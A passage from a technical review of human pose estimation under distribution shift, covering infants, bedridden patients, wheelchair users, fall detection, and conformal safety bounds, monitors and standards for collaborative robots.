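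Adjusting to each image takes time. ClothHMR leaves its networks unchanged but also adjusts its output to each image, in 40 rounds of fitting. At 25 frames a second, a system has 40 ms per frame, so each round would have to finish within 1 ms, including comparing the body's outline and depth with the image. A longer delay is acceptable on a clothes shop's website but not for a robot arm beside a worker. ESCAPE saves time by applying a quick correction to most images and making slower updates only for those it scores as out-of-distribution, but this makes it slowest on unfamiliar images, where a delay may matter most.

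The lack of true labels is a more basic problem. Without them, a system has to adapt toward some other estimate, such as detected keypoints or an outline, even when that estimate is wrong. Fitting to poor estimates can be less accurate than leaving a good prediction alone. In ClothHMR's ablation, Gao and colleagues replaced the large vision model with three older networks, and the error after fitting was 61.4 mm on THuman2.0 and 78.7 mm on EMDB. TokenHMR had lower errors on the same trimmed images without any fitting, at 56.1 and 73.3 mm.

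Unusual poses are likely to make this worse, because 2D detectors also make more mistakes on them. If a detector confuses the legs of a person hanging upside down, adaptation moves the estimated body toward the wrong leg positions, and matching the keypoints more closely does not reveal the mistake. When the updates change the network's weights, an error can carry over to later frames and other people, whereas a method that fits each image separately starts afresh with the next one.

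Updating the weights also makes earlier test results less useful. A failure region or a PDP score describes the network that the testers examined, and after an hour of adaptation the deployed network has different weights. Its operator would have to limit how far the weights can change, regularly reset them to the tested version, or repeat the tests on the adapted network.

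## Studies with patients, infants, wheelchair users and workers

The data used to train pose estimators includes few newborns, wheelchair users, patients under blankets or older people who have fallen, though hospitals and care homes would use the estimators on these people. Body, posture and surroundings all differ from the training data at once, so, as in cross-dataset tests, the causes of an error are hard to separate. Studies of these groups also add a second step that can fail. A fall detector, for example, uses a sequence of estimated poses to decide whether someone has fallen, and that decision can be wrong even when the poses are perfect, while a poor pose does not always make it wrong.

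### Infants

Clinicians can recognise a high risk of cerebral palsy by watching how a young baby moves when lying undisturbed on its back. This general movement assessment requires trained observers, so several teams are trying to automate it with pose estimators. In *Comparison of marker-less 2D image-based methods for infant pose estimation* (2025), Jahn, Flügge and colleagues tested estimators on 31 infants aged 4 to 16 weeks. Research assistants marked the keypoints by hand in 4,500 frames from two cameras, one directly above the cot and one angled down from the foot end. The table gives the percentage of estimated keypoints whose distance from the hand-marked ones was within 10% and 5% of the infant's torso length, or roughly 2.5 and 1.3 cm.

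| Estimator | Training images | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTPose | Adults | 84.6 | 59.5 |
| HRNet | Adults | 82.6 | 59.1 |
| OpenPose | Adults | 79.5 | 53.7 |
| MediaPipe | Adults | 71.0 | 40.0 |
| AGMA-HRNet48 | Infants in another study | 84.3 | 59.4 |
| AggPose | Infants in another study | 75.6 | 52.4 |
| ViTPose, retrained | Infants in this study | 93.9 | 79.6 |

Jahn and colleagues tested the retrained network only on infants who were not in its training set, but the room, cameras and annotators stayed the same. AGMA-HRNet48, which was trained on similar recordings made elsewhere, beat the ordinary HRNet by less than 2 points. If unfamiliar infant bodies were the main problem, training on other infants should have helped more. Much of the gain from retraining is therefore probably specific to this recording setup and to how these annotators placed the labels.

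The results for hips fit this explanation. The two assistants disagreed more about hips than about any other keypoint, and retraining cut the average hip error by 61%. A network can reduce this error by learning where a particular annotator tends to place the hip, without getting better at finding the baby's body.

All the estimators and the human annotators were more accurate from directly above than from the diagonal camera. Accuracy depends on the angle between the camera and the body. A camera above a baby on its back has a frontal view, while one above a standing adult captures mostly head and shoulders, which would explain the poor results on overhead photographs in SA1B-Hard. Jahn and colleagues point out that their diagonal view corresponds to filming a standing adult from close to the floor, which people rarely do. PoseExaminer's agents likewise found many more failures when the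 camera tilted up or down relative to the body. Missing training views can't fully explain the gap, though, because retraining on the diagonal view did not close it. From the foot end, a raised leg also often hides the knee or hip behind it.

Recordings made at home are less uniform. Sotoodeh, Ossmy and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pose estimation in newborn infants*, ran six estimators on 22 home videos of eight newborns, with 2,640 hand-labelled frames. RTMPose did best, with an average precision of 55, while MediaPipe scored 20 and OpenPose 16. RTMPose's developers report 78.8 on COCO, but the gap may be exaggerated because COCO's scoring software doubles a constant that sets how far a keypoint may be from its label, and the formula in the newborn paper does not. The ranking of the six estimators is therefore more reliable than the comparison with COCO.

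Camera position had the largest effect. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, RTMPose averaged 0.80 in the front view and 0.55 in what Sotoodeh and colleagues call the top view, where OpenPose scored almost zero. They report that OpenPose struggled when the baby appeared upside down, so this view was probably filmed from the head end. That would match the large errors on inverted adults in earlier tests. RTMPose also scored lower when babies wore a loose onesie, at 0.62 compared with 0.79, but those babies lay on a grey background with little contrast, and eight infants are too few to separate the effects of clothing and background.

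An inaccurate estimator can still be good enough for a simple decision. *Quantifying Arm and Leg Movements in 3-Month-Old Infants Using Pose Estimation* (Rosales, Simsic and colleagues, 2024) compared MediaPipe's output with human coding of arm and leg movements in 12 infants, half of whom had complex congenital heart disease. The system found 94% of the movements, and about one in seven of its detections was false. MediaPipe was among the least accurate estimators in both comparisons above, but counting movements requires only that a keypoint moves when the limb does, so a constant error, such as a knee always placed 3 cm too high, doesn't affect the count.

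General movement assessment is harder because it concerns the quality of movement, which jitter or swapped legs in the estimated pose would distort. *Automatic infant 2D pose estimation from videos* (2024) reports that estimators often misplace crossed legs. Jahn and colleagues leave open whether more accurate poses would improve movement classification.

Labels are also less certain in a hospital. Cardinale, Proietti and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation*, collected 5,456 frames of 46 preterm infants at a hospital in Ancona, where casts, medical devices and carers' hands often hide the limbs. Their method, REMIND, looks for wrong labels by tracking the error at each keypoint during training. The error on a correct label usually falls, while the error on a wrong one falls less and more erratically. When Cardinale and colleagues moved 3% to 21% of the keypoints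 at random, REMIND separated moved from unmoved ones with an AUC of at least 93%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be random, however. If a neonatologist always marks a hidden ankle too close to the knee, the network can learn this bias as easily as it learns correct labels, and the training error would not reveal it.

### Patients under blankets

A blanket hides most of the body, so much of the estimate comes from the pose prior. *In-Bed Pose Estimation* (Yazıcı, Colantonio and Ekenel, 2024) reviews attempts to add the missing evidence with thermal infrared cameras, depth cameras and pressure maps. Some systems use no colour images, which protects the patient's privacy. Cardinale and colleagues describe a similar approach in neonatal intensive care, where a study of 24 infants found that combining colour, depth and infrared made estimates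 more robust.

Another option is to train the estimator on images of people under blankets. In *BlanketGen2-Fit3D*, Karácsony, Carmona and Cunha (2025) added computer-generated blankets to an existing set of images and fine-tuned a small version of ViTPose on them. On test images with generated blankets, it placed 97.7% of keypoints correctly, 4.4 percentage points more than the same network fine-tuned without the blankets. The same program generated the training and test blankets, so this is weak evidence about performance with hospital bedding. They also tested the network on people under real blankets, and conclude only that the method has the potential to help there.

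### Wheelchair users

*WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,464 images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos of everyday activities, sports and dance. Crowd workers labelled the keypoints. A standard network from Detectron2, a public software library, often placed the legs on the wheels or the upper body when the user was turned away from the camera. It usually did well from the front, where a wheelchair user looks much like anyone else sitting down.

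Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on about 70,000 computer-generated images at a time. The figures are average precision on the real photographs:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Finding the person | Keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 63.1 |
| Rendered people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 53.3 |
| Rendered wheelchair users, same figures and backgrounds | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Rendered wheelchair users, best settings | 69.5 | 67.9 |

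The second row is a control. Training on rendered people without wheelchairs made the network worse, so the improvement came from the wheelchairs and seated poses rather than from synthetic images in general. This is good evidence that a gap in the training data caused many of the errors. Most of the gain was in locating the person. The original network usually detected wheelchair users but drew the box too small, cutting off part of the body.

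Retraining also introduced new errors. The share of ankles placed correctly rose from about 44% to 78%, but the share of hips fell from about 80% to 65%. The rendered users all had two legs resting on the footrest, and the retrained network drew legs in that position on people who had none. It also detected people in empty wheelchairs. The stronger prior it learned from the new images helps when a wheel hides someone's legs but causes errors when the legs are absent.

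SMPL has the same limitation because its template has all four limbs. Two wheelchair users with artificial legs told Huang and colleagues that they wanted a skeleton that could be adapted to their bodies. Researchers have started to collect data for this purpose. *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2026) presents a dataset of people who use running prostheses.

A recent estimator can work well on people in wheelchairs. In *SAFER-Activities*, Lamsal, Wickramatilake and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,324 instances of people in wheelchairs in laboratory images. Without retraining, ViTPose-H scored 91.5 on them, higher than its 78.8 on COCO. Knees, ankles and heads had the most errors. The conditions were easy, with one room and little variation in lighting, and the volunteers were not regular wheelchair users.

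### Posture and injury risk at work

Ergonomists rate working postures with scoring systems such as RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment), which turns joint angles into a risk score. Pose estimators could do this continuously. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention such systems for surgeons and dentists in *Automated Ergonomic Risk Assessment of Wheelchair Users During Cabinet Interaction*. Their own system rates wheelchair users as they open cabinets and drawers, using a lifting network to estimate 3D pose from a single camera.

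In tests with 30 people, Xu and colleagues' system had a root-mean-square joint-angle error of 7.5 degrees, compared with 18.6 degrees for Microsoft's Kinect v2 depth camera. The Kinect's error was unusually high, as Xu and colleagues cite typical errors of 8.5 to 13 degrees for it. Their system assigned the right risk class 84% of the time. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, which implies that about 53% agreement would be expected by chance.

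Some of the wrong classes may come from the scoring rather than the pose. Ordinary RULA scores jump at fixed angles, so a 3-degree error near a boundary can change the result, while a 15-degree error elsewhere may not. Xu and colleagues replaced the jumps with gradual transitions. Only 14 of the 30 participants were experienced wheelchair users. Xu and colleagues stress that people simulating wheelchair use move differently, so an average over both groups could hide larger errors for real users.

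When assessing workers' risk of strain injury, a consistent bias is worse than a rare large error. These injuries build up over months, so one misplaced elbow in a thousand frames hardly affects the estimate of total strain. A system that always underestimates how far a worker raises their arm could rate a harmful job as safe.

### Detecting falls from poses

For SAFER-Activities, Lamsal and colleagues filmed 46 adults aged 18 to 58 who acted out falls and everyday movements. A detector finds the person, ViTPose-H estimates the 2D pose, and a classifier labels the action from 48 consecutive frames. Lamsal and colleagues compared this with classifiers that use general image features instead of a skeleton. After training in the laboratory, they tested everything on new people there and on five other people in a home. The table shows the F1 score for falls, which combines the share of alarms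 that are correct (precision, $P$) with the share of falls found (recall, $R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$:

| Input to the classifier | Laboratory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| 2D skeleton | 92.7 | 80.1 |
| 3D skeleton, lifted from 2D | 92.4 | 80.3 |
| Image features from VideoMAE | 89.5 | 49.0 |
| Image features from CLIP | 84.9 | 9.9 |
| Image features from DINOv3 | 87.8 | 0.0 |

A pose estimator can make the whole system more robust, because the skeleton leaves out the furniture and wallpaper that changed between the two places. The home score for lying still was 93.2, higher than for falling, even though estimators do poorly on lying bodies. A classifier can detect that a body is horizontal from an imprecise pose.

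Lamsal and colleagues trace most of the failures they saw on outside videos to the pose stage, where the detector missed the person or furniture hid so much of the body that the skeleton was poor. Their scores may understate this problem because the preprocessing they describe, for both training and testing, drops any clip in which five or more of the 48 frames lack keypoints. A fall during which the estimator lost the person could therefore be excluded from the test instead of counted as missed.

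### Staged and real falls

Nearly all fall datasets show healthy volunteers falling on purpose. According to *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026), older people's real falls are slower and more varied, and often happen at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms. Volunteers also tend to get up within seconds, while the people who most need help stay on the floor.

Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *OmniFall*, measured how well training on staged falls prepares a system for genuine ones. They relabelled eight staged datasets in a uniform way and added 818 videos of real accidents. They also generated 12,000 videos with a video model. Their classifier works directly on the video, without estimating a pose. The table gives F1 scores for the fall itself and for "fallen", the state of lying on the ground afterwards:

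| Training data | Fall, same dataset | Fall, real accidents | Fallen, same dataset | Fallen, real accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 93.0 | 52.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 | 97.7 | 33.1 |
| UP-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 | 57.1 | 3.2 |
| All eight staged datasets | – | 61.2 | – | 39.4 |
| Generated videos | – | 64.2 | – | 42.3 |

The drop is severe, but acting may not be the cause, because the accident videos also have moving cameras, outdoor scenes and clutter. Generated falls are no more genuine than acted ones, yet training on them gave slightly better results than training on all eight staged datasets together, probably because they cover far more places and people. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from unfamiliar surroundings, which should affect a skeleton-based system less. Running Lamsal and colleagues' classifier on the accident videos would test this.

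Body-worn sensors, which do not register clothes or backgrounds, provide evidence that the movement itself differs between simulated and real falls. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a detector trained on simulated falls systematically missed real falls with a lower impact, because it had learned that a fall means a hard landing. The comparison uses a single set of clinically verified falls. A classifier that receives skeletons could learn the same false rule, since a hard landing also produces fast-moving keypoints. A perfect pose estimator would not correct this error.

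A more accurate pose estimate would not solve the "fallen" problem either. Someone who has collapsed and someone who is resting can have identical joint positions. They differ in what happened before, where they are lying and whether they can get up. Schneider and colleagues also tried two general-purpose models that accept video and text, and on UP-Fall these labelled at least 95% of fallen people as just lying down. A care-home alarm that made this mistake would not alert staff to the fall.

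The accident videos are also a poor guide to false alarms, because Schneider and colleagues chose clips with a clearly visible fall. On these clips, the classifier trained on Le2i wrongly reported a fall in 5.2% of the segments without one. Segments lasted 2.4 seconds on average, so sixteen waking hours contain 24,000 of them, and the same error rate at home would produce more than 1,200 false alarms a day. The true number would be lower because ordinary life contains fewer fall-like movements than accident videos, but even 1% of that rate would produce 12 false alarms a day.

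Older people are still largely missing from this evidence. Schneider and colleagues consider it ethically impractical to record their falls and call the accident videos a close substitute. Lamsal and colleagues describe another compromise, a dataset in which actors re-enacted real nursing-home falls in 72 scenarios, including what happened after the fall. Re-enactment makes the sequence of events more realistic, but the actors still don't match older people in age, strength or reflexes.

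### What injury reports could show

All of these studies measure errors on recordings, so they can't show whether a pose error has injured anyone. Incident reports could in principle, but a missed fall would be hard to trace to an estimator. The system produces no alarm, and the report records only that staff found someone on the floor. Even if the operator kept the video, an investigator would have to work out whether the camera had a view of the person, whether the estimator found the joints and whether the classifier classified the fall correctly from them. The camera may not have had a view of the person at all. In the eight-day home test of *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, the camera's view included the floor on only one day.

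An absence of reported injuries would therefore be weak evidence of safety, particularly without a record of how many hours such systems have run and how many falls happened in front of them. When a machine strikes a worker, the failure is easier to trace because the time of contact is known and the controller may have logged the estimated position.

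## Error bounds, warnings and safety standards

An industrial robot that works near people needs a safety function, a part of its control system that prevents injuries, for example by stopping the arm before it reaches someone. If a pose estimator helps decide when the arm stops, it is part of that function, and the manufacturer has to account for its errors when showing how often the function fails dangerously. The accuracy measures in the earlier sections don't give that rate.

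### What a safety function must show

ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from PL a (the lowest) to PL e. Each level corresponds to a range of PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, commonly aim for PL d, according to Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. For PL d,

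$$10^{-7}\le\text{PFH}_D<10^{-6}$$

At the upper limit, a robot would have one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running.

Testing alone can hardly show this. Suppose that engineers run a robot for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure. If the true rate were $\lambda$ failures per hour, the chance of such a clean record would be $e^{-\lambda T}$. To rule out a rate of $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

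$$T\ge\frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}}\approx 3.0\text{ million hours}$$

That is 342 years for one robot, or almost three and a half years for 100 robots running day and night. Retraining the network would mean starting the test again, because the results apply only to the version tested.

Nobody can convert an average error in millimetres into such a rate, because the average hides the worst errors and leaves out how long they last and whether anyone is near the robot at the time. An estimator that averages 20 mm of error but loses track of an arm once an hour would be much more dangerous than one that is always off by 55 mm, which would be fairly easy to make safe by keeping the robot an extra 60 mm away from every joint.

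### From camera images to a stopped robot

Thumm and colleagues try to make a learned estimator safe by surrounding each estimated joint with a margin whose size comes from statistics. Their system works as follows:

1. Two cameras film the person. A network adapted from YOLO26, a fast object detector, predicts the positions of 13 joints in each image, together with a covariance matrix that describes how uncertain each position is.
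2. Triangulation combines the two views into 3D joint positions and carries the uncertainty over.
3. A second network takes the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement, and predicts the next ten, or 0.4 seconds. The system needs this forecast because a robot cannot stop instantly.
4. A program draws a sphere around each predicted joint. Capsules between neighbouring joints, widened by the thickness of the body part, cover the limbs.
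5. Two monitors check whether the image and the recent movement resemble the training data. If an image looks out-of-distribution, the system replaces its pose with one from an earlier forecast.
6. Every 4 milliseconds, a control program called SARA shield plans the robot's next small movement followed by a complete stop. If the arm would stay clear of all the capsules until it had stopped, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the stop from the last plan that passed the check.

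The robot starts at rest and only makes movements that end in a checked stop, so it can always halt safely. This holds only if the person stays inside the capsules.

### How conformal prediction sets the margin

The spheres come from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to draw a region around a prediction that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For each held-out example $i$, joint $j$ and future time step $k$, Thumm and colleagues compute the score

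$$A^j_k(i)=\frac{\lVert p^j_{k,i}-\hat p^j_{k,i}\rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C^j_{k,i})}}$$

The score is the distance between a joint's true and predicted positions, divided by the standard deviation that the network predicted in the direction where it was most uncertain. A score of 3 therefore means that the joint was three of these standard deviations from its predicted position.

With $n$ held-out examples, the program sorts the scores and uses the one in position $\lceil(1-\epsilon)(n+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\alpha^j_k$. In use, the sphere around a joint has radius $\alpha^j_k\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C^j_k)}$. Thumm and colleagues set $\epsilon=0.0001$, so each sphere should contain its joint 99.99% of the time. This setting requires at least 9,999 examples, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score.

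The guarantee holds even for an inaccurate network, which gets larger spheres. But it requires the data in use to be exchangeable with the held-out data, a condition that distribution shift breaks. Roughly, exchangeable means that the two come from the same source, so that swapping examples between them would make no statistical difference.

Even without a shift, the 99.99% is an average over all inputs. If a worker crouches in one frame out of 10,000, the spheres could miss a joint in every crouching frame and still meet the promised rate. A conformal bound can therefore hold despite a failure region of the kind PoseExaminer finds, if people rarely enter it.

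Calibration still makes a great difference. For comparison, Thumm and colleagues used the network's own covariances without calibrating them and assumed normally distributed errors, which gives a threshold of about 4.6 for every joint. On test recordings from Human3.6M, joints then fell outside their spheres 68 times as often as intended, so the network was badly overconfident even on the kind of data it had been trained on.

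Where the calibration takes place also matters. Thumm and colleagues cite an earlier method that calibrated its forecasts in a network's internal representation, with a target coverage of 95%. On Human3.6M, coverage was 79% when measured in the space of actual joint positions, where collisions would happen.

### Deriving a failure rate

To avoid millions of hours of testing, Thumm and colleagues split the failure rate into parts. A prediction failure $F$ occurs if at least one joint leaves its sphere at any of the ten time steps. A dangerous failure $D$ occurs if the robot touches the person during a movement that the shield had approved. With $N_h$ checks per hour,

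$$\text{PFH}_D=N_h\,P(F)\,P(D\mid F),\qquad N_h=\frac{3600\text{ s}}{0.004\text{ s}}=900{,}000$$

The probability of a prediction failure, $P(F)$, was estimated from recordings of one Human3.6M actor, on which 436 predictions failed. Consecutive forecasts use almost the same movement and so are not independent. Reducing the effective sample size to account for this gave an upper limit of 1.3% on $P(F)$.

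For $P(D\mid F)$, they replayed the failed predictions around a simulated robot that was picking up and placing objects. They put the person at random positions and angles 265 billion times, and four placements ended in a dangerous contact. This gives an upper limit of about $8.1\times10^{-11}$, and so

$$900{,}000\times0.013\times8.1\times10^{-11}\approx9.5\times10^{-7}$$

which is just inside the range for PL d. The confidence level is 99.999%.

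This method has the advantage that the human data has to support only the 1.3% limit. Even at this confidence level, fewer than 1,000 independent movement samples without a failure would be enough. The remaining evidence comes from simulation, which shows that nearly all prediction failures are harmless. At 25 forecasts a second, a 1.3% failure rate would mean more than 1,000 failed forecasts an hour, but the person is usually out of the robot's reach when they happen.

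The margin is thin, since a fifth contact in the simulation would have raised the bound to about $1.03\times10^{-6}$, outside PL d. More placements would probably restore the margin, and only computing time limits their number. But they would not add new human movements, because every placement replays one of the same 436 failures by the same actor.

### Smaller spheres and what they cost

Thumm and colleagues compared their spheres with a simpler forecast that uses ISO 13855, a standard on how far safeguards must be from a hazard. This version starts from the estimated pose and assumes that any body part can move in any direction at 2 metres per second. The table gives the results on Human3.6M:

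| Method | Joints outside their spheres, per million | Median volume (m³) | 95th percentile of volume (m³) | Bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed | 5 | 0.686 | 3.244 | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Conformal, one threshold per joint and time step | 160 | 0.090 | 0.651 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Conformal, single threshold for everything | 1 | 0.413 | 6.352 | $1.9\times10^{-8}$ |
| Network's own uncertainty | 6,800 | 0.011 | 0.174 | $1.6\times10^{-2}$ |

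The main version of the system, in the second row, has a median volume of 0.090 m³, 7.6 times smaller than the ISO method's 0.686 m³. Spheres of these volumes have radii of 28 cm and 55 cm, so the improvement in distance is only about twofold. This difference could still determine whether a robot can keep working beside someone.

The smaller spheres are less safe than the ISO method's. They miss 32 times as many joints, and their bound on PFH_D is six times as high. The single-threshold version is safer than the ISO method on both measures, but its median volume is only 40% smaller, and its largest spheres are almost twice the size of the ISO method's. Most of the sevenfold reduction therefore comes from allowing as many failures as PL d permits, which is legitimate but leaves no margin for unfamiliar conditions.

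The bound in the last row is one dangerous failure in 62 hours. A robot that relied directly on the network's uncertainty estimates would not qualify for PL d.

### Conditions behind the bound

The figure of $9.5\times10^{-7}$ depends on how people behave near the robot. In the simulation, one person is always within 10 metres and is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. Someone who works in the robot's path for the whole hour has 26 times the exposure. If dangerous failures rose in proportion, the bound would be about 25 times the limit for PL d. The system also assumes that exactly one person is always present, and Thumm and colleagues defer handling people who enter or exit the workspace to future work.

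The evaluation excluded all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, because ISO 13855 assumes that no body part does. This makes the comparison between the methods fair, but it also removes the sudden movements that a forecast is most likely to get wrong, such as a stumble or a hand snatched away from something hot.

The calibration data came from half of the recordings of one actor, and the test data came from another actor in the same studio. Joints left their spheres 160 times per million, although the target was 100. The excess could be due to chance, since consecutive frames are far from independent, or to a small effect of switching actors. A factory with different cameras, clothes and tasks would be a much larger change than a new actor.

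Thumm and colleagues also ran their system on a real robot arm and report that the arm stopped before the operator could reach it in every instance they tested, but they do not say how many there were. The setup used one camera with a built-in depth sensor instead of two ordinary cameras, so the failure rate from Human3.6M does not apply to it.

Speed is another open problem. Processing took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, while the cameras deliver a frame every 40 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 cm in 66 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues list guaranteed response times as future work.

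They also say that the bound is necessary but not sufficient for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, self-diagnosis, protection against faults that disable several parts at once, and measures against software errors. Their system has a single channel and no backup hardware, so it cannot by itself meet the requirements for a fault-tolerant design.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

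The bound holds only for familiar data, so monitors are needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. They use sketched Lanczos uncertainty, which estimates how much the network's output would change if its weights changed slightly. High sensitivity to weight changes that training left almost unconstrained suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Thumm and colleagues set the thresholds so that about one in ten calibration inputs counts as out-of-distribution.

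Stopping the robot at each such warning would make it nearly useless, so the system fills the gap with an earlier forecast. It accepts new forecasts again after three good images in a row. Requiring a full history of 50 good images would have left the system without a usable history in 16.6% of time steps. The replacement scheme cut this by 24%, to 12.6%, and raised the average forecast error by only 1.9%. These figures come from Human3.6M recordings, although the paper's introduction describes the result as fewer interruptions in real-world operation.

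These numbers also imply that rejected images come in long runs. If they had occurred one at a time, requiring 50 good images in a row would have left almost no usable time steps. A forecast covers only 0.4 seconds, so a long run uses up the replacement poses it provides.

Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage guarantee does not extend to old forecasts reused in place of a pose, but argue that these are more likely than unfamiliar inputs to resemble the calibration data. That is plausible when a camera glitch causes the warning, but less reassuring when the person has done something unexpected, because the old forecast predicts that they would carry on as before.

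There is little evidence so far that the monitors catch dangerous errors. On the test data, filtering out the inputs they flagged removed 2 of the 436 prediction failures, whereas discarding a tenth of the inputs at random would have removed about 44. The failures may have come from ordinary-looking movements that changed direction suddenly, which no check for unfamiliar images could catch.

The monitors passed easy tests. The image monitor distinguished Human3.6M images from a dataset of tigers with an AUC of 99.8%, and the movement monitor distinguished real movements from ones with shuffled frames (98.6%). A worker kneeling under a conveyor resembles the training data much more than a tiger does, but may still cause a large error.

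### Estimators that report their own confidence

An estimator can also give a warning directly, by reporting how uncertain it is about each body. Dwivedi, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *POCO*, added such an output to HMR-EFT, PARE and a third estimator, CLIFF. Their starting point is a network that minimises, for each image,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert\theta_g-\theta\rVert^2+\frac12\log\sigma^2$$

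where $\theta_g$ is the correct pose, $\theta$ the predicted one and $\sigma$ the reported uncertainty. A large $\sigma$ reduces the first term when the pose is wrong but increases the second, so the lowest total comes from reporting a $\sigma$ that matches the size of the error. POCO replaces the normal distribution behind this formula with a more flexible one that depends on the image. It also feeds the predicted pose into the part of the network that computes $\sigma$, so that a pose that fits the image badly can raise the uncertainty.

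Dwivedi and colleagues tested the HMR-EFT version on 3DPW, which it had not trained on. The correlation between reported uncertainty and pose error was 0.31 with the simple formula and 0.52 with POCO, so confidence tended to fall as error rose on these unfamiliar images. The estimates also became slightly more accurate, with MPJPE falling from 92.5 to 88.5 mm.

A correlation of 0.52 between reported uncertainty and error is too weak for a safety function, because uncertainty then accounts for only about 27% of the variation in error. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, rejecting the most uncertain tenth of images would catch only a little over half of the worst 1% of errors. Real errors do not, so this estimate is rough, and the paper does not report how many large errors came with high confidence. An imperfect warning is still useful for video editing, one of the uses that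 Dwivedi and colleagues demonstrate, because software can discard the doubtful frames and fill the gaps from their neighbours.

Networks of this type may also be least reliable when a pose is missing from their training data, which is when a warning matters most. Dwivedi and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by too little training data. A network learns the first kind easily because its training images include many blurred and hidden limbs, on which it makes large errors. It has no examples of the second kind because those would have to come from poses outside its training data. It could therefore predict a wrong pose with high confidence for an upside-down gymnast in sharp focus. Thumm and colleagues also note that in unseen situations the error tends to grow faster than the predicted uncertainty.

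In *UT-HMR*, Wang, Rambhatla and colleagues (2026) predict a covariance for the whole body pose, which can represent linked errors in several joints. They divided players in ice hockey footage into four equal groups by predicted uncertainty, and the average error rose at each step from the least to the most uncertain group. But they had fine-tuned UT-HMR on footage from the same dataset, so the result does not show whether predicted uncertainty tracks error on unfamiliar input. The reference poses came from SAM 3D Body, so for blurred or half-hidden players the measured error partly reflects that estimator's mistakes.

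UT-HMR's developers also fine-tuned it for a soccer dataset. A simple test of whether its warnings still work in another sport would have been to run the hockey version on the soccer images without further training. A harder test would be to search automatically for failures in any of these estimators and record the confidence reported for each one. If an estimator reported high confidence for most of its failures, its confidence scores would offer little protection.

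### Stop zones or learned estimators

Current practice mostly avoids these problems. Under ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, the robot usually halts when someone enters a marked stop zone. A laser scanner at the edge of the zone can trigger the halt without recognising a person, because the system treats every object in the zone as human.

The argument for relying on devices such as scanners for safety is that they do not depend on what a person looks like or is doing. A pose estimator can fail on someone who is wearing a coat, using a wheelchair or crouching, but that person still interrupts a scanner's beam. Engineers can also protect against random hardware faults in a scanner by adding a second one, but a second copy of a pose estimator would fail on the same poses as the first. Even two different estimators may share many failures, because their developers use the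 same few datasets.

Thumm and colleagues, whose work Toyota and Volkswagen supported, argue that stop zones are too conservative. A zone has to allow for the full reach of a person's arms even when they hang at the person's sides, so the robot stops for people it could never have touched. A robot that always stops for people also cannot hand someone a tool. Stop zones suit homes and hospitals poorly, because people move freely there and a care robot may have to touch a patient. If a learned estimator comes with a bound on its failure rate, the argument goes, engineers can judge it by the same number as any other safety component.

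How far the two positions conflict depends on whether the estimator can override the scanner. If it can only add stops, for instance by slowing the robot before anyone reaches the scanner's zone, its errors waste working time but do not make the robot less safe. If it can cancel a scanner's stop because the person's hand seems far enough from the arm, any joint it misplaces could lead to an injury. Most of the efficiency that Thumm and colleagues hope for requires letting the estimator cancel stops.

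The evidence does not yet support giving an estimator that authority. The one available bound comes from recordings of two actors in a studio, and the monitors meant to detect departures from those conditions missed almost all of the failures. Both problems can be solved in principle. The case for learned estimators would be considerably stronger with calibration recordings from many workers in the workplace, including rare postures, and a monitor that reliably flagged large errors.

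### Standards and law in December 2026

The current edition of ISO 13849-1 dates from 2023. The current edition of ISO 10218 dates from 2025 and replaced the 2011 edition, though Thumm and colleagues cite a 2021 version. They also use the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which ISO replaced in 2024. Neither ISO 13849-1 nor ISO 10218 sets an accuracy in millimetres for a pose estimator. A risk assessment of the particular use determines the performance level that a safety function must reach.

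UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case rather than a specific failure rate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its intended surroundings. An automated search for failures could form part of that evidence, though it can't establish a failure rate.

In the European Union, the 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to new robots. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace it on 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". An estimator that keeps adapting in use would clearly belong in this category, but whether the term also covers a network whose weights are fixed after training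 is open to dispute.

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment. The requirements are meant to address, among other risks, poor robustness and accuracy. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both their dates and their scope:

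| Use of AI | Where the high-risk requirements will stand | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in most other regulated products | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
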